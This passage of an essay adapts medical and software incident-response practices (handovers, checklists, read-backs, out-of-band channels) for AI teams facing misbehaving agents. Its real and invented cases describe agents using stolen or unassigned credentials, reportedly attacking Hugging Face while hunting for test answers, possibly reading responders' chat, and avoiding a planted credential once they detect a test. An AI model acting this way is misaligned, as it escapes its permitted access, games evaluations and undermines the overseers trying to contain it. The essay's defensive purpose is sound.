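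I-PASS also came with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, observation by senior doctors and a poster campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered. A team that copies only the five headings may get much less benefit.

Hospitals seem to find it easier to adopt the I-PASS format than to reproduce its results. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 written handovers and found that most of the targeted elements were still better 18 months after training, but that readmissions had not changed significantly. Other hospitals have struggled to keep staff using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic template raised compliance from 73%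 to 96%. An AI team could easily add such a template to its incident channel.

### How SBAR compares

SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) is the older and simpler format. Hospitals use it mainly for brief calls, such as a nurse asking a doctor to come and see a patient.

A recent review of 12 handover tools rated the evidence that I-PASS improves patient safety as moderately certain, based on ten studies, two of them randomised. It rated the evidence for SBAR as low in certainty, drawing on two earlier reviews in which only 5 of 11 and 15 of 28 studies were about handovers. The ratings describe the certainty of the evidence for each format, so they don't show that I-PASS works better than SBAR.

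The formats also suit different tasks. SBAR ends with a recommendation, which a responder needs when waking an executive to ask for a decision. It has no place for contingency plans or the receiver's own summary, which both matter to someone taking charge for the next eight hours.

### A handover from London to San Francisco

Suppose the incident commander for eval 212 is in London and hands over at 18:00 UTC to a colleague in San Francisco, where it is 10:00 in winter. The written part might look like this:

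| I-PASS element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | Level 2. It becomes level 3 if an agent reached anything outside the company. |
| Summary | Agents in eval 212 shared a password, and someone used it on the build server at 14:37. We paused 212 at 14:41 and revoked the password at 14:58. We have not shown that an agent made the log-in. |
| Action list | Ana: list files changed on the build server since 14:37, by 20:00. Luis: check eval 213 for shared files, by 19:00. |
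| Contingency plans | If any file has changed without explanation, isolate the server and page security. If 213 has the same shared files, pause it first and discuss it afterwards. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new commander summarises the situation in their own words, and the old one corrects it. |

All times are in UTC. Everyone on the action list works in San Francisco, because an action assigned to someone in London would wait until morning. The contingency plans matter most when the people who understand the incident are asleep, because without the plans the new commander has to wake someone or guess.

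The outgoing commander should write the handover note before calling the new commander, so that they can focus on what is unclear during the call. An hour's overlap between shifts leaves time for both, and for any questions the new commander has later.

A handover is also a good time to catch fixation, because the new commander has not yet committed to an explanation. But a confident summary can easily pass the old shift's mistake on to the new one. To avoid this, the new commander could first read only the observations in the log, write down what they think is happening, and then read the summary. This would take perhaps ten minutes, and any disagreement would be worth discussing before the old shift leaves. No trial appears to have tested this order of reading.

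### Checklists in simulated emergencies

The benefit of checklists is clearest in emergencies that are rare but well understood. In a simulation trial published in 2013, 17 operating-room teams from three American hospitals managed 106 crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with them.

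This is strong evidence because each team served as its own comparison and the effect was large. In a response with 20 essential steps, a team would miss four or five from memory and about one with a checklist. However, the trial measured whether teams followed recommended steps, not whether real patients survived. The researchers also knew which crises the teams would face and had a suitable checklist ready for each. An AI developer can write a checklist for a stolen password, but there is no agreed sequence of steps for a model that behaves strangely.

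Judging by a simulation of cardiac arrest, "pause the evaluation and save its logs" is probably a better checklist item than "communicate clearly". Mommers and colleagues describe the simulation, in which Watkins and colleagues compared three aids. Teams did better technically with an aid that listed medical steps, but worse with one that covered only teamwork, and neither improved their teamwork.

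### The dispute over the surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is meant for every operation, not only emergencies. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the planned procedure, introduce themselves and discuss likely problems. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported no significant benefit from its introduction across Ontario.

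| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | With help from the researchers and a local team | By themselves, while the province required them to report their use |

Both studies compared results before and after the change, without a control group. The Ontario study's estimate is much more precise because its sample was far larger.

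Defenders of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety expert, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used it. The hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box without anyone stopping to listen. The study also measured results over only three months, which may be too little time for surgeons to change their habits.

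This explanation requires that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks in most Ontario operations. Deaths fell by about 47% in the eight hospitals and by 9% in Ontario. If a properly used checklist prevents 47% of deaths and an ignored one prevents none, then only about a fifth of Ontario's operations involved proper use. Even a reduction of about 20%, the most favourable figure within Ontario's margin of error, would put proper use below half. The early study probably overestimated the benefit, and some Ontario hospitals probably also used the checklist badly. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

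Later observational research hasn't settled the matter. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) associates the checklist with better outcomes, but cautions that hospitals where its use is routine may simply provide better care. For an AI developer, the dispute is mainly a reason to be wary of relying on a mandate. If managers order every team to complete a form before an evaluation and then count the forms, teams will probably complete them, but not necessarily do the checks carefully.

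### Where checklists fail

A checklist can mislead a team when the event is unfamiliar. Stachowski and colleagues noticed on rewatching their recordings that weaker control-room crews let the written procedure determine how they understood the event, while stronger crews used it as a tool and also talked in ways it did not prescribe. They had not planned to test this, but the observation fits the other risks that Mommers and colleagues list for such aids, which include fixation, distraction and picking the wrong one. A team that opens its checklist for a stolen password may spend an hour replacing passwords without asking why agents in separate runs were cooperating.

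As a safeguard, the team can begin with steps that make sense whatever the cause, such as pausing the run, saving its records and blocking restarts. It can then set a time to review whether the more specific checklist still fits the facts.

Steps also go out of date. An AI developer may replace its computing clusters, tools and staff within a year, so a responder using a January checklist in October could end up looking for a server that no longer exists or a colleague who has left. Each checklist needs an owner and a date, and the team should follow it literally in every drill. If someone says "we'd skip that step now" during a drill, the team has found a mistake that could have delayed the response to a real incident.

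Ticking without checking is harder to prevent, because the completed list looks the same either way. An item that requires a fact is more difficult to tick by habit than one that requires a yes:

| Easy to tick | Harder to tick without checking |
|---|---|
| Have all copies of the model stopped? | List each system searched, who searched it and when. |
| Has someone saved the logs? | Link the saved copy and give the time of its last entry. |
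| Is it safe to restart? | Describe what has changed about the model's behaviour, and the evidence for it. |

The last of these would have been hard to complete before OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July. But people under pressure can write an empty sentence almost as easily as tick a box, so someone who did not fill in the checklist should read the answers before the team acts on them.

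## Voice, text and secure channels in a distributed team

In the invented example, the team has handled most of its response to eval 212 in one chat channel. It could also have used a voice call or a shared document, and each suits a different part of the work.

| | Voice call | Chat channel | Shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Replies in seconds | Replies in seconds or hours | Slow to write, quick to read |
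| Record | None unless someone takes notes | Complete but long | Short and current, if someone maintains it |
| Interruption | Everyone stops other work | Frequent notifications, which people can mute | Very little |
| Joining late | Someone has to brief the newcomer | The newcomer scrolls through old messages | The newcomer reads a page |
| Several time zones | Poor, because someone has to be awake | Good, but replies may wait until morning | Good |
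| Best use | Urgent decisions, disagreements, handovers | Instructions, read-backs, quick questions | Incident log, current summary, checklists |

These ratings are judgements, but the ones about speed can be supported with simple arithmetic. People typically speak at about 150 words a minute, type at 45 and read at 240, so a 300-word update takes two minutes to say, nearly seven to type and just over one to read. If *n* people need the update, a call uses 2(*n* + 1) minutes of staff time and a typed message uses 6.7 + 1.25*n*. The message takes less staff time when more than six people need it, but they wait nearly seven minutes for it. A call therefore suits a commander and two engineers deciding whether to isolate a server, while text suits telling 30 colleagues afterwards.

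Text is much slower than a call for clearing up misunderstandings across time zones. Suppose an engineer in London sends a colleague in Singapore a vague question at 17:30, when it is 01:30 there. At 09:00 his time, he asks what she means, she explains when she gets to work, and he answers. That takes nearly 16 hours, while a call would have taken a minute, so it is better to wake someone if the question is urgent.

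The main weakness of a call is that people who weren't on it learn nothing. Before it ends, one named person should post the decision and the reason for it in the log.

### Research on virtual teams

Boris Baltes and colleagues (2002) pooled experiments comparing groups that made decisions face to face with groups that used computers. The computer groups were generally slower, less effective and less satisfied. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies and found that teams that relied more on technology were better at sharing facts that only one member knew, but communicated less openly overall.

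Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of "hidden profiles", exercises in which each member of a group has some of the facts and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. Groups talked far more about facts that everyone had than about facts that one person held. They were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members had all the facts from the start. Whether groups met in person or used computers made no clear difference.

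Much of this research involved students solving artificial problems, and it usually compared remote communication with meeting in person, which a distributed team can't do. The findings suggest that moving an argument from chat to a call will probably settle it faster, but won't bring out a fact that only one person knows. The incident commander still has to ask people by name what they have seen.

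Some teamwork habits may also be harder to keep up in text. In the chat-based medical game, van Peppen and colleagues saw that even experts did little to prevent fixation and made little use of aids such as checklists. They suspect that typing instead of talking was partly responsible, but they couldn't confirm this because no group played by voice.

### Coordination costs in software outages

Laura Maguire's doctoral research, which also raised the objection that a single commander can become a bottleneck, is the closest field study of distributed response. Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, describes 62 incident responses that she examined at four organisations over three years. (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep online services running.)

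In an article for ACM Queue (2019), Maguire describes an outage that began at 9:22 one morning, when a user asked whether others were seeing errors. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. Within seven minutes they had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. By the tenth minute, the group had grown to ten and had contacted three other support teams and a channel of 4,700 users.

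Maguire uses "costs of coordination" to mean the extra effort that working together requires. To bring in one more specialist, for example, a responder has to work out which skill is missing, find someone who has it, contact them, wait for a reply, prepare a briefing and arrange access to the right tools. Nobody notices this work on a normal day, but in an emergency it falls on the people who are already busiest.

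The software blog Surfing Complexity (2026) points out that the effort also grows with the size of the group. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, ten people form 45, and twenty form 190. Not every pair needs to talk, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

Chat makes it easy to add people but hard to brief them. According to Maguire, the people with the scarcest skills often join late, when there is least time for a briefing. A half-page summary at the top of a shared document would help. Briefing six specialists aloud for ten minutes each takes an hour of a responder's time, while keeping the summary up to date might take 15 minutes.

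Maguire contrasts chat with NASA's mission control during shuttle flights, where staff could "look in and listen in" on colleagues' work without interrupting it. Off-duty controllers could catch up on a problem before anyone asked for their help, and people with no assigned task sometimes saw the problem differently. A chat channel offers something similar. Maguire notes in the conference abstract *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* that several hundred people may follow a channel and anticipate when responders will need them. But these followers can also distract the core team so much that it moves to a private channel.

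This research shows in detail how engineers coordinate, but it can't show how much time coordination adds to a response. Difficult outages involve more people and take longer to fix, so a response with many people may be slow because the fault is hard. When Maguire presented her results, she was also working for Jeli.io, a company that was turning them into a product.

Two interview studies suggest that the problems also occur outside her four organisations. Begel and Nagappan (2009), in *Coordination in Large-Scale Software Development*, report 31 interviews with members of a 300-person Microsoft team that depended on groups in Boston and Hyderabad. Communication and capacity were among the issues that most affected coordination, in ordinary development work rather than an emergency. Rodrigo Werlinger and colleagues (2010) interviewed 16 computer security practitioners about how they diagnose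 incidents. They described highly collaborative work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Interviews with so few people can't show how common a problem is, but this reliance on tacit knowledge is a good reason to be careful about whom a response leaves out.

### How side channels split the team's knowledge

A side channel is a private chat or call that some responders use alongside the main one. In Maguire's cases, engineers repeatedly set them up because they could not concentrate while newcomers asked for updates. This let them concentrate, but colleagues in the main channel could no longer see what they found.

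Suppose Chloe and Priya discover over direct messages that the password from eval 212 also opens the storage system for saved models. Meanwhile, Luis posts in the main channel that agents in eval 213 are sharing files. The commander reads only Luis's message and treats 213 as a minor problem. If she had known what the password opened, she would have paused 213 immediately.

In the earlier calculation, three odd facts pointed to danger only when the team considered them together. If each fact is in a different private chat, three sensible groups can each conclude that probably nothing is wrong.

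Maguire argues that engineers form side channels to cope with real overload, so it is a mistake to treat them as a breach of procedure and try to ban them, as reviewers often do after an outage. She recommends making it easy for small groups to split off while keeping other responders informed of their progress. An AI team could give each group a thread that every responder can read and one person to report back every 20 minutes, even if there is nothing new. Three groups would then send the commander nine messages an hour, well below the 20 that the commander in the earlier example could handle.

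### Secrecy against reach

Threads that every responder can read don't help someone who isn't part of the response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that only authorised staff see incident records. It also recommends coordinating with the appropriate people inside and outside the organisation, so that everyone who needs to be involved can play their part. These aims conflict when nobody yet knows who needs to be involved.

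Keeping the group small reduces several risks. Nelson and colleagues point out that the records may describe security flaws and name people who may have acted improperly. If news of the investigation spreads, someone might delete evidence to hide a mistake or simply to tidy up. Outside attackers could also learn about a flaw from a leak before engineers have fixed it. Each account that can read the channel is also one more that an agent could misuse.

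The argument for messaging a wide group is that someone outside the response may recognise the pattern. If OpenAI's researchers already knew in early July that the models tended to build message boards, asking the whole research staff might have been enough to find that out.

Suppose a developer has 200 researchers, each with a 1% chance of recognising a behaviour and a 0.1% chance of leaking what they hear.

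| | Ask 5 people | Ask 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone recognises it | 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% | 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% |
| Chance that someone leaks it | 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% |

The numbers are invented, and the chances are really very uneven. Five people who trained the model may be more useful than the other 195 put together. But an 18% chance of a leak is acceptable only if the leak would do little harm, so the team should ask widely about the behaviour and keep the sensitive details to a few people. A rule for widening access might look like this:

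1. The commander starts with a small channel for passwords, security flaws, names and the full log.
2. Within 15 minutes of pausing the run, the commander asks everyone who trains, tests or runs models a question without those details, such as "Has anyone seen agents in separate runs leave files for one another? Please phone Ana."
3. Anyone who recognises the behaviour joins the small channel unless the commander records a reason to refuse.
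4. If nobody can explain the behaviour after an hour, the commander adds one person from each specialist team that isn't yet involved.

The strongest objection to posting a question to everyone in company chat is that a suspected model might read it. Pausing the run first reduces this risk, but other copies of the model may still be running. If the model might have access to chat, the commander should instead phone the people most likely to know the answer. Asking the five best-informed people provides much, though not all, of the benefit of asking 200.

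### Out-of-band channels

An out-of-band channel is a means of communication that does not depend on the systems under investigation. According to the security blogger MalwareJake (2014), the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, compromised the British sites of PayPal and eBay in February 2014. The companies' responders coordinated over their normal email, and the hackers could read one responder's messages. When an employee remarked that using this email was a bad idea, the hackers tweeted about it, though most intruders would have kept quiet and continued reading.

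AI agents have since come close to the same position. OpenAI lists Hugging Face's messaging platform among the services its research model accessed in July, so the agents did more than obtain credentials for it. The responders' discussion may well have been available to them there, though this doesn't show that any agent read it.

Business Standard reports that outside security researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company initially disregarded their warnings. There is no evidence that a model used these bugs, but a model that is good at finding security flaws might find similar ones.

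The current NIST guide (Nelson et al.) recommends setting up ways to coordinate in advance and sharing information securely, but leaves the details to other publications because methods change so often. It does not mention out-of-band channels, though an older edition recommended having several separate communication mechanisms in case one fails.

NIST's catalogue of security controls also includes SC-47, a control for alternate communication paths. Open Security Architecture's *SC-47 Alternate Communications Paths* reproduces NIST's reasoning that a single incident could otherwise disrupt every path leaders use to give directions. CSF Tools' *SC-47* lists the control only in the high baseline for operational technology, such as factory and power equipment. NIST's standard baselines omit it, even for high-risk systems. An AI developer could therefore follow the standard baselines and still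 have no alternative to its usual chat.

Much of this advice is about channels that stop working. A channel that an intruder can read is harder to deal with, because it still works and nobody has an obvious reason to leave it. A team therefore needs a rule for when to switch to another channel. It could switch whenever the suspected model may have credentials for the chat system, the log-in system behind it or a responder's computer. If ten people each lose ten minutes to an unnecessary switch, the team wastes less than two hours of work.

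The security consultant Hudak (2022) advises in *To OOB, or Not to OOB* against using any normal company infrastructure for the backup channel. This rules out a second chat app if people log in to it with the same company account. It also rules out a server that works only on the company's private network, since intruders may get onto that network too, as agents did when they used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's. It can also rule out desk phones, which may run over the company's internet connection. Mobile phones and a separately registered messaging service are probably the simplest choice, with a list of numbers that staff can open while company systems are down.

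Hudak also recommends setting up the channel before an incident, testing it (including file storage), and checking legal requirements. The legal check matters because messages on personal phones may disappear or be hard to collect when a regulator or court asks for them. The scribe can keep the log on a separate laptop or paper. Nelson and colleagues list a paper logbook among the ways to record an investigation.

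A second channel can also confirm that a message is genuine. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), part of a public database of attack methods and defences, recommends this for industrial control systems. If Ben receives "Resume eval 212" from the commander's chat account, he can't be sure that the commander wrote it, so he should phone the commander on a number he already has. He shouldn't rely on an incoming call, because software can now imitate a familiar voice.

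Switching to a backup channel makes it harder to reach the colleague who recognises the pattern, because few people will have joined the channel before an incident. The team can keep ordinary coordination in company chat and move to the backup channel only the plans that would help a model avoid containment, such as which system responders will isolate next.

### AI assistants in the response

Responders also use AI to investigate incidents. Hugging Face first noticed the July intrusion with the help of language models that sort security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify stolen credentials. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of days. Without AI, its responders would have been far slower than the agents they were investigating.

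An assistant that summarises a channel can read everything in it. If the assistant runs on the suspected model, or an agent has gained access to the assistant's account, restricting the channel to a few people achieves little. An assistant that can post or run commands is a bigger risk, because the logs it reads may contain text written by the suspected agents, and it might treat that text as instructions. When someone declares an incident, the team could remove every assistant from the channel, then bring back one that can only read a copy of the logs.

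Summaries can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on scientific texts and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Newer models may do better, and incident logs differ from scientific texts, but the same mistake would be serious during an incident. The log entry for eval 212 recorded that someone had used a password. A summary that read "an agent logged in to the build server" would present a 70% guess as fact.

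Checking a random sample of the events an assistant dismisses can miss rare but important errors. Suppose an assistant reads 17,000 events and dismisses 16,000 as routine. A responder checks 300 of those at random and finds no mistakes. She can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but that still allows for up to about 160 wrongly dismissed events, and the one that matters could be among them. She should also search directly for events that would change the plan, such as any use of the stolen password. Every claim in a summary should link to the original record.

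AI developers have a further problem, because the assistant they normally use may be the suspected model or a closely related one. It might leave out evidence against itself or share the blind spot that made the behaviour look harmless. It might also be unavailable. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the weights of the whole family of models involved in the attack, so a team that relied on one of them to search logs would have lost its main tool halfway through the investigation. A model from another company avoids most of these risks, but using it through that company's service means sending the company the logs.

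Safeguards on a model hosted by another company may also block requests for help with an incident. When Hugging Face submitted its logs to commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on its own hardware, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

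Hugging Face did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. A provider can't easily tell a responder from an attacker, since both may submit the same commands. One solution is to verify responders in advance, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Responders would still depend on an outside service, and in this case on OpenAI's models, which would have been an awkward choice in July.

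Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on the company's own hardware before an incident. As part of vetting, the team could give the model the logs of a solved incident and compare its account with the investigators' findings. The team should also reserve enough hardware to run it, on machines the suspected model can't reach.

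## Applying the practices to an informal ML team

When a small research team starts to suspect a problem with its model, it usually has no shift rota, dispatcher or procedure. Guidance on AI incidents could fill that gap, but most of it concerns attackers, regulators and customers, and very little covers what colleagues should tell one another.

### What AI-specific guidance covers

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Four of the criteria matter for communication during an incident:

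| What the framework should specify | Scores |
|---|---|
| How to decide whether to develop or release a model | 50% or more for ten of the 12 developers |
| Who owns each risk | 75% for Microsoft, 50% for NVIDIA and Anthropic, 25% or less for the rest |
| How to escalate and respond in an emergency | 75% for NVIDIA, 50% for Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 10% or less for five others |
| How staff can raise concerns safely | 90% for Anthropic and G42, 75% for Microsoft and xAI, 25% or less for the rest |

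Stelling and colleagues single out only NVIDIA for promising regular safety drills. In general, developers have written most clearly about decisions they have weeks to prepare for, such as whether to release a model, and are much vaguer about how to respond to an alarm at six in the evening.

The scores measure what companies have written, not what their staff do, so a good score may not help in that situation. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the highest mark for an advisory committee. But a committee can consider only what reaches it, and in early July 2026 even the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know about the agents' message board. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading five may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. That might apply to NVIDIA's drills.

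The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is more specific about roles. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a machine-learning engineer declares the incident and takes the model offline, while the incident commander is accountable for both decisions. The table of roles also lists lawyers as people to consult about taking a model offline. This makes sense for a product with paying customers but is a poor rule for a test that goes wrong at night. The table doesn't show what the engineer may do alone if the commander is asleep. CoSAI advises companies to prepare message templates for staff as well as outsiders, but its chapter on communication covers only regulators and the wider security community.

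The most detailed example of escalation is older and concerns models already on sale. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a security team learns from journalists that people are misusing a model. The team's manager takes the matter to the company's head of information security, and they follow a playbook written for such cases. The paper recommends settling in advance who has the authority to decide, which is good advice for any team. But a six-person research group is unlikely to have a security team, a playbook or a head of information security.

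The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, is easier to adapt. It lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions, how people communicate during and after an incident, and when to keep watching a system instead of intervening. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because understanding a failure can take weeks and the team has to do something with the system in the meantime. For an experiment, one line in the run's description might be enough: "If in doubt, freeze all the agents and keep their machines."

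In-Q-Tel also runs a 60-minute role-play exercise in which a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased, while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Almost any team could spare the hour, but Brennen reports no results, so it is unclear whether participants respond better afterwards. An ML team should also change the scenario, because a biased detector does not keep acting while people discuss it or read their messages, as an AI agent might. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also held exercises, mainly to improve cooperation between companies and government, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

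Gruetzemacher's paper on loss of control mostly concerns national measures, such as shutting down networks or power supplies, but a small team can use its distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an adversary, he recommends measures that someone authorises step by step and keeps in place until the threat has gone. An automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone sending or reading a message, but a person still has to decide when to lift it, and lifting it before removing the threat brings the danger back.

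Government guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the US standards agency NIST was still planning its recommendations for incidents caused by misuse or malfunction. The paper's examples of malfunction include reward hacking, in which a model scores well by cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test.

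### How ML teams work

No published study appears to describe how researchers at a leading AI developer communicate when a model alarms them, but interviews with other practitioners give a partial picture. Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who work on machine learning in products such as chatbots and self-driving cars. The engineers valued trying out ideas quickly, but they also described bad habits, including running experiments just to keep expensive chips busy and making up explanations for results after seeing them. A team with these habits will hesitate to pause a run and will easily think of an innocent reason for odd behaviour.

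Nadia Nahar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations and found that unclear responsibilities and poor documentation often caused trouble between data scientists and software engineers. The study is about building products, so it may not describe research teams well.

Published records show that monitoring a training run resembles shift work. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B, its engineers took turns watching the run and kept a dated log. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When Meta trained Llama 3, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, but only three required significant manual work.

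Large training runs therefore already have people watching them and a routine for stopping and resuming. However, these people mainly look for broken hardware and signs that the model has stopped learning, and their graphs may look normal even while the model is using a stolen password. Evaluations probably get less attention than training, because one researcher can start an evaluation and leave it running overnight.

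Another habit to watch for is trying to reproduce a fault before reporting it. This is sensible with ordinary software, but Microsoft points out that a model given the same prompt may produce harmful output today and something different tomorrow. A researcher who waits for the behaviour to recur may wait a long time, and the agent may meanwhile be doing something worse.

### Which practices transfer

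The table below assumes a team with a loose hierarchy and few formal shifts, where runs belong to individuals and most discussion happens in chat. The confidence ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these practices on such a team.

| Practice | What the evidence relied on | Does an ML team have it? | Adaptation | Confidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis training | Instructors, and emergencies with known treatments | Rarely | A one-hour drill every few months in the team's real channels | Low to moderate |
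| Phrases for speaking up | Listeners who recognise the phrases and hear them immediately | No | Written triggers that name whom to page and how soon | Low for the phrases, moderate for the triggers |
| Incident commander | A leader with some instruction, and a procedure everyone knows | Usually neither | Whoever answers the page takes command, using a one-page guide | Moderate |
| Closed-loop communication | Spoken requests and immediate replies | No, because replies in text can take minutes | Restate the job's details, and phone after two minutes of silence | High for catching the wrong job, moderate for unread messages |
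| Scheduled recaps | Everyone present at a natural break in the work | Only if people agree on a time | A timer, and a question to a named person | Low to moderate |
| Structured handover | Regular shifts and trained staff | Rarely | Hand over whenever the commander stops work, in writing and then by phone | Moderate |
| Checklists | A known emergency with agreed steps | Only for parts of the problem, such as a stolen password | A few opening steps that suit any cause | High for those steps, low for finding the cause |
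| Backup channel | Past intrusions, not trials | Yes, since intruders can read its chat too | A phone group that doesn't use company log-ins | Moderate |

Read-backs have one of the highest ratings because the best evidence for them comes from laboratory staff on the telephone, who are in much the same position as an engineer in London giving a job number to a colleague in California.

Appointing a leader made little difference in the trials, despite the popularity of the commander role. Ten minutes of instruction did make teams faster, so the one-page guide probably matters more than appointing a commander.

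Handover is harder to judge because the hospitals that reduced errors also trained and observed their staff, and an ML team is unlikely to do either. If defenders of crisis training are right that the practices work only together, several of these ratings are too high for a team that adopts just one or two practices.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A team of six has three people in London and three in California. It is December, so London is on UTC and California is eight hours behind. Maya, in California, owns eval 88, in which agents repair broken software. She stayed up until 6 a.m. to start it, then went to bed with her phone on silent.

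At 18:10 UTC (10:10 for Maya), Tom is reading transcripts in London and sees that an agent logged in to the company's file storage six minutes earlier with a credential from another project. The team gave the agents no credentials for this task. Tom can read the transcripts but doesn't have permission to pause the run.

He messages Maya, gets no answer, and at 18:12 pages Farah, who is on call in London. He separates what he saw from what he doesn't know: "This is a Level 2 incident. An agent in eval 88 logged in to file storage at 18:04 with a credential from another project. I don't know how it got the credential, and I haven't checked the other agents. Maya owns the run and isn't answering. I've linked the transcript. Please take this."

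Nobody knows yet whether the credential also opens company chat, so Farah writes to the team's backup phone group at 18:15: "I'm declaring an incident for eval 88. I'm the incident commander. Please keep this out of company chat until we know what the credential opens."

A minute later, she gives everyone available a task: "Tom, keep the log and save a copy of that transcript. Diego, you're the technical lead. Wen, keep phoning Maya until she wakes up." Diego and Wen are at work in California. Oskar, the sixth member and the team's leader, is on a flight, but Farah doesn't need his permission to continue.

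At 18:17 she sends the stop order: "Diego, please pause all the agents in eval 88. Keep their machines and logs, and don't delete anything."

Diego looks up the job before he replies: "Pausing eval 88 now. 20 agents on the west cluster, started 13:40. Keeping machines and logs."

The read-back reveals a mistake. Tom's list of transcripts shows 40 agents, so he replies that 20 are missing. Diego searches again and finds that Maya had split the evaluation between two computing clusters and given the other half a different name. At 18:24 he reports: "All 40 agents paused, 20 at 18:18 and 20 at 18:24. Status pages for both clusters linked."

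If Diego had answered "OK", he would have paused half the agents and reported in good faith that he had finished. Restating the details exposed the error, but only because Tom had a list to compare them with. If nobody had known how many agents there were, the read-back would have sounded right and 20 agents would have kept running.

Farah then asks Diego to revoke the credential, and at 18:45 she posts a recap: "All 40 agents are paused, and the credential no longer works. It opened file storage but not chat. We think there's about a 70% chance that the agent found it in a shared folder, though Maya may have supplied it. If it was in the folder, agents in other runs could have found it too, so Diego is checking. Wen, you've been reading the agent's reasoning. What doesn't fit with this explanation?"

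Wen replies that the agent used the credential after writing that it belonged to another project. This is the most important fact so far, and she might not have mentioned it unasked, because the team was busy discussing the folder. Moving the credential would fix the leak, but it wouldn't stop the agent from using another project's credential if it found one again.

Maya wakes at 19:20 and confirms that she didn't supply the credential. The California team takes over on-call duty at 20:00, and Farah sends Wen a written handover before phoning her: "This incident is level 2. It becomes level 3 if an agent reached anything outside the company. All of eval 88 has been paused since 18:24. Diego will list the other runs that can read the shared folder by 21:30. If any of them has used a credential from it, pause that run before investigating. Nobody restarts eval 88 tonight. Please tell me how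 you understand this."

Wen answers on the phone: "I'm in command now. Eval 88 stays paused, and I can pause the other runs without asking anyone. We've closed the leak, but we don't know why the agent was willing to use the credential." Farah confirms this and goes home.

The next day at 17:00 UTC, Oskar and Wen write down the restart decision: "We will not restart eval 88 in its old form. Maya may run ten agents on machines that can't reach file storage. We'll leave them a fake credential that opens nothing. If an agent tries it, the run stops automatically. We'll review the results after two hours, before anyone adds more agents."

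Their decision covers both the leak and the agent's behaviour, unlike OpenAI's restart on 7 July. But a clean result would be only weak evidence that the agent has stopped using what it finds, because it may leave the fake credential alone if it detects signs of a test.

The team took 14 minutes from Tom's discovery to pause every agent. That speed depends on an invented detail, that Farah and Diego both answered within minutes. Even so, the story shows a weakness that is easy to fix: the first person to see the problem could not pause the run.

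### A minimum version for six people

A team of this size doesn't need a dedicated incident team or expensive software. It could start with the following:

1. Everyone has permission to pause any run, including runs they don't own. This permission doesn't let them delete or resume anything.
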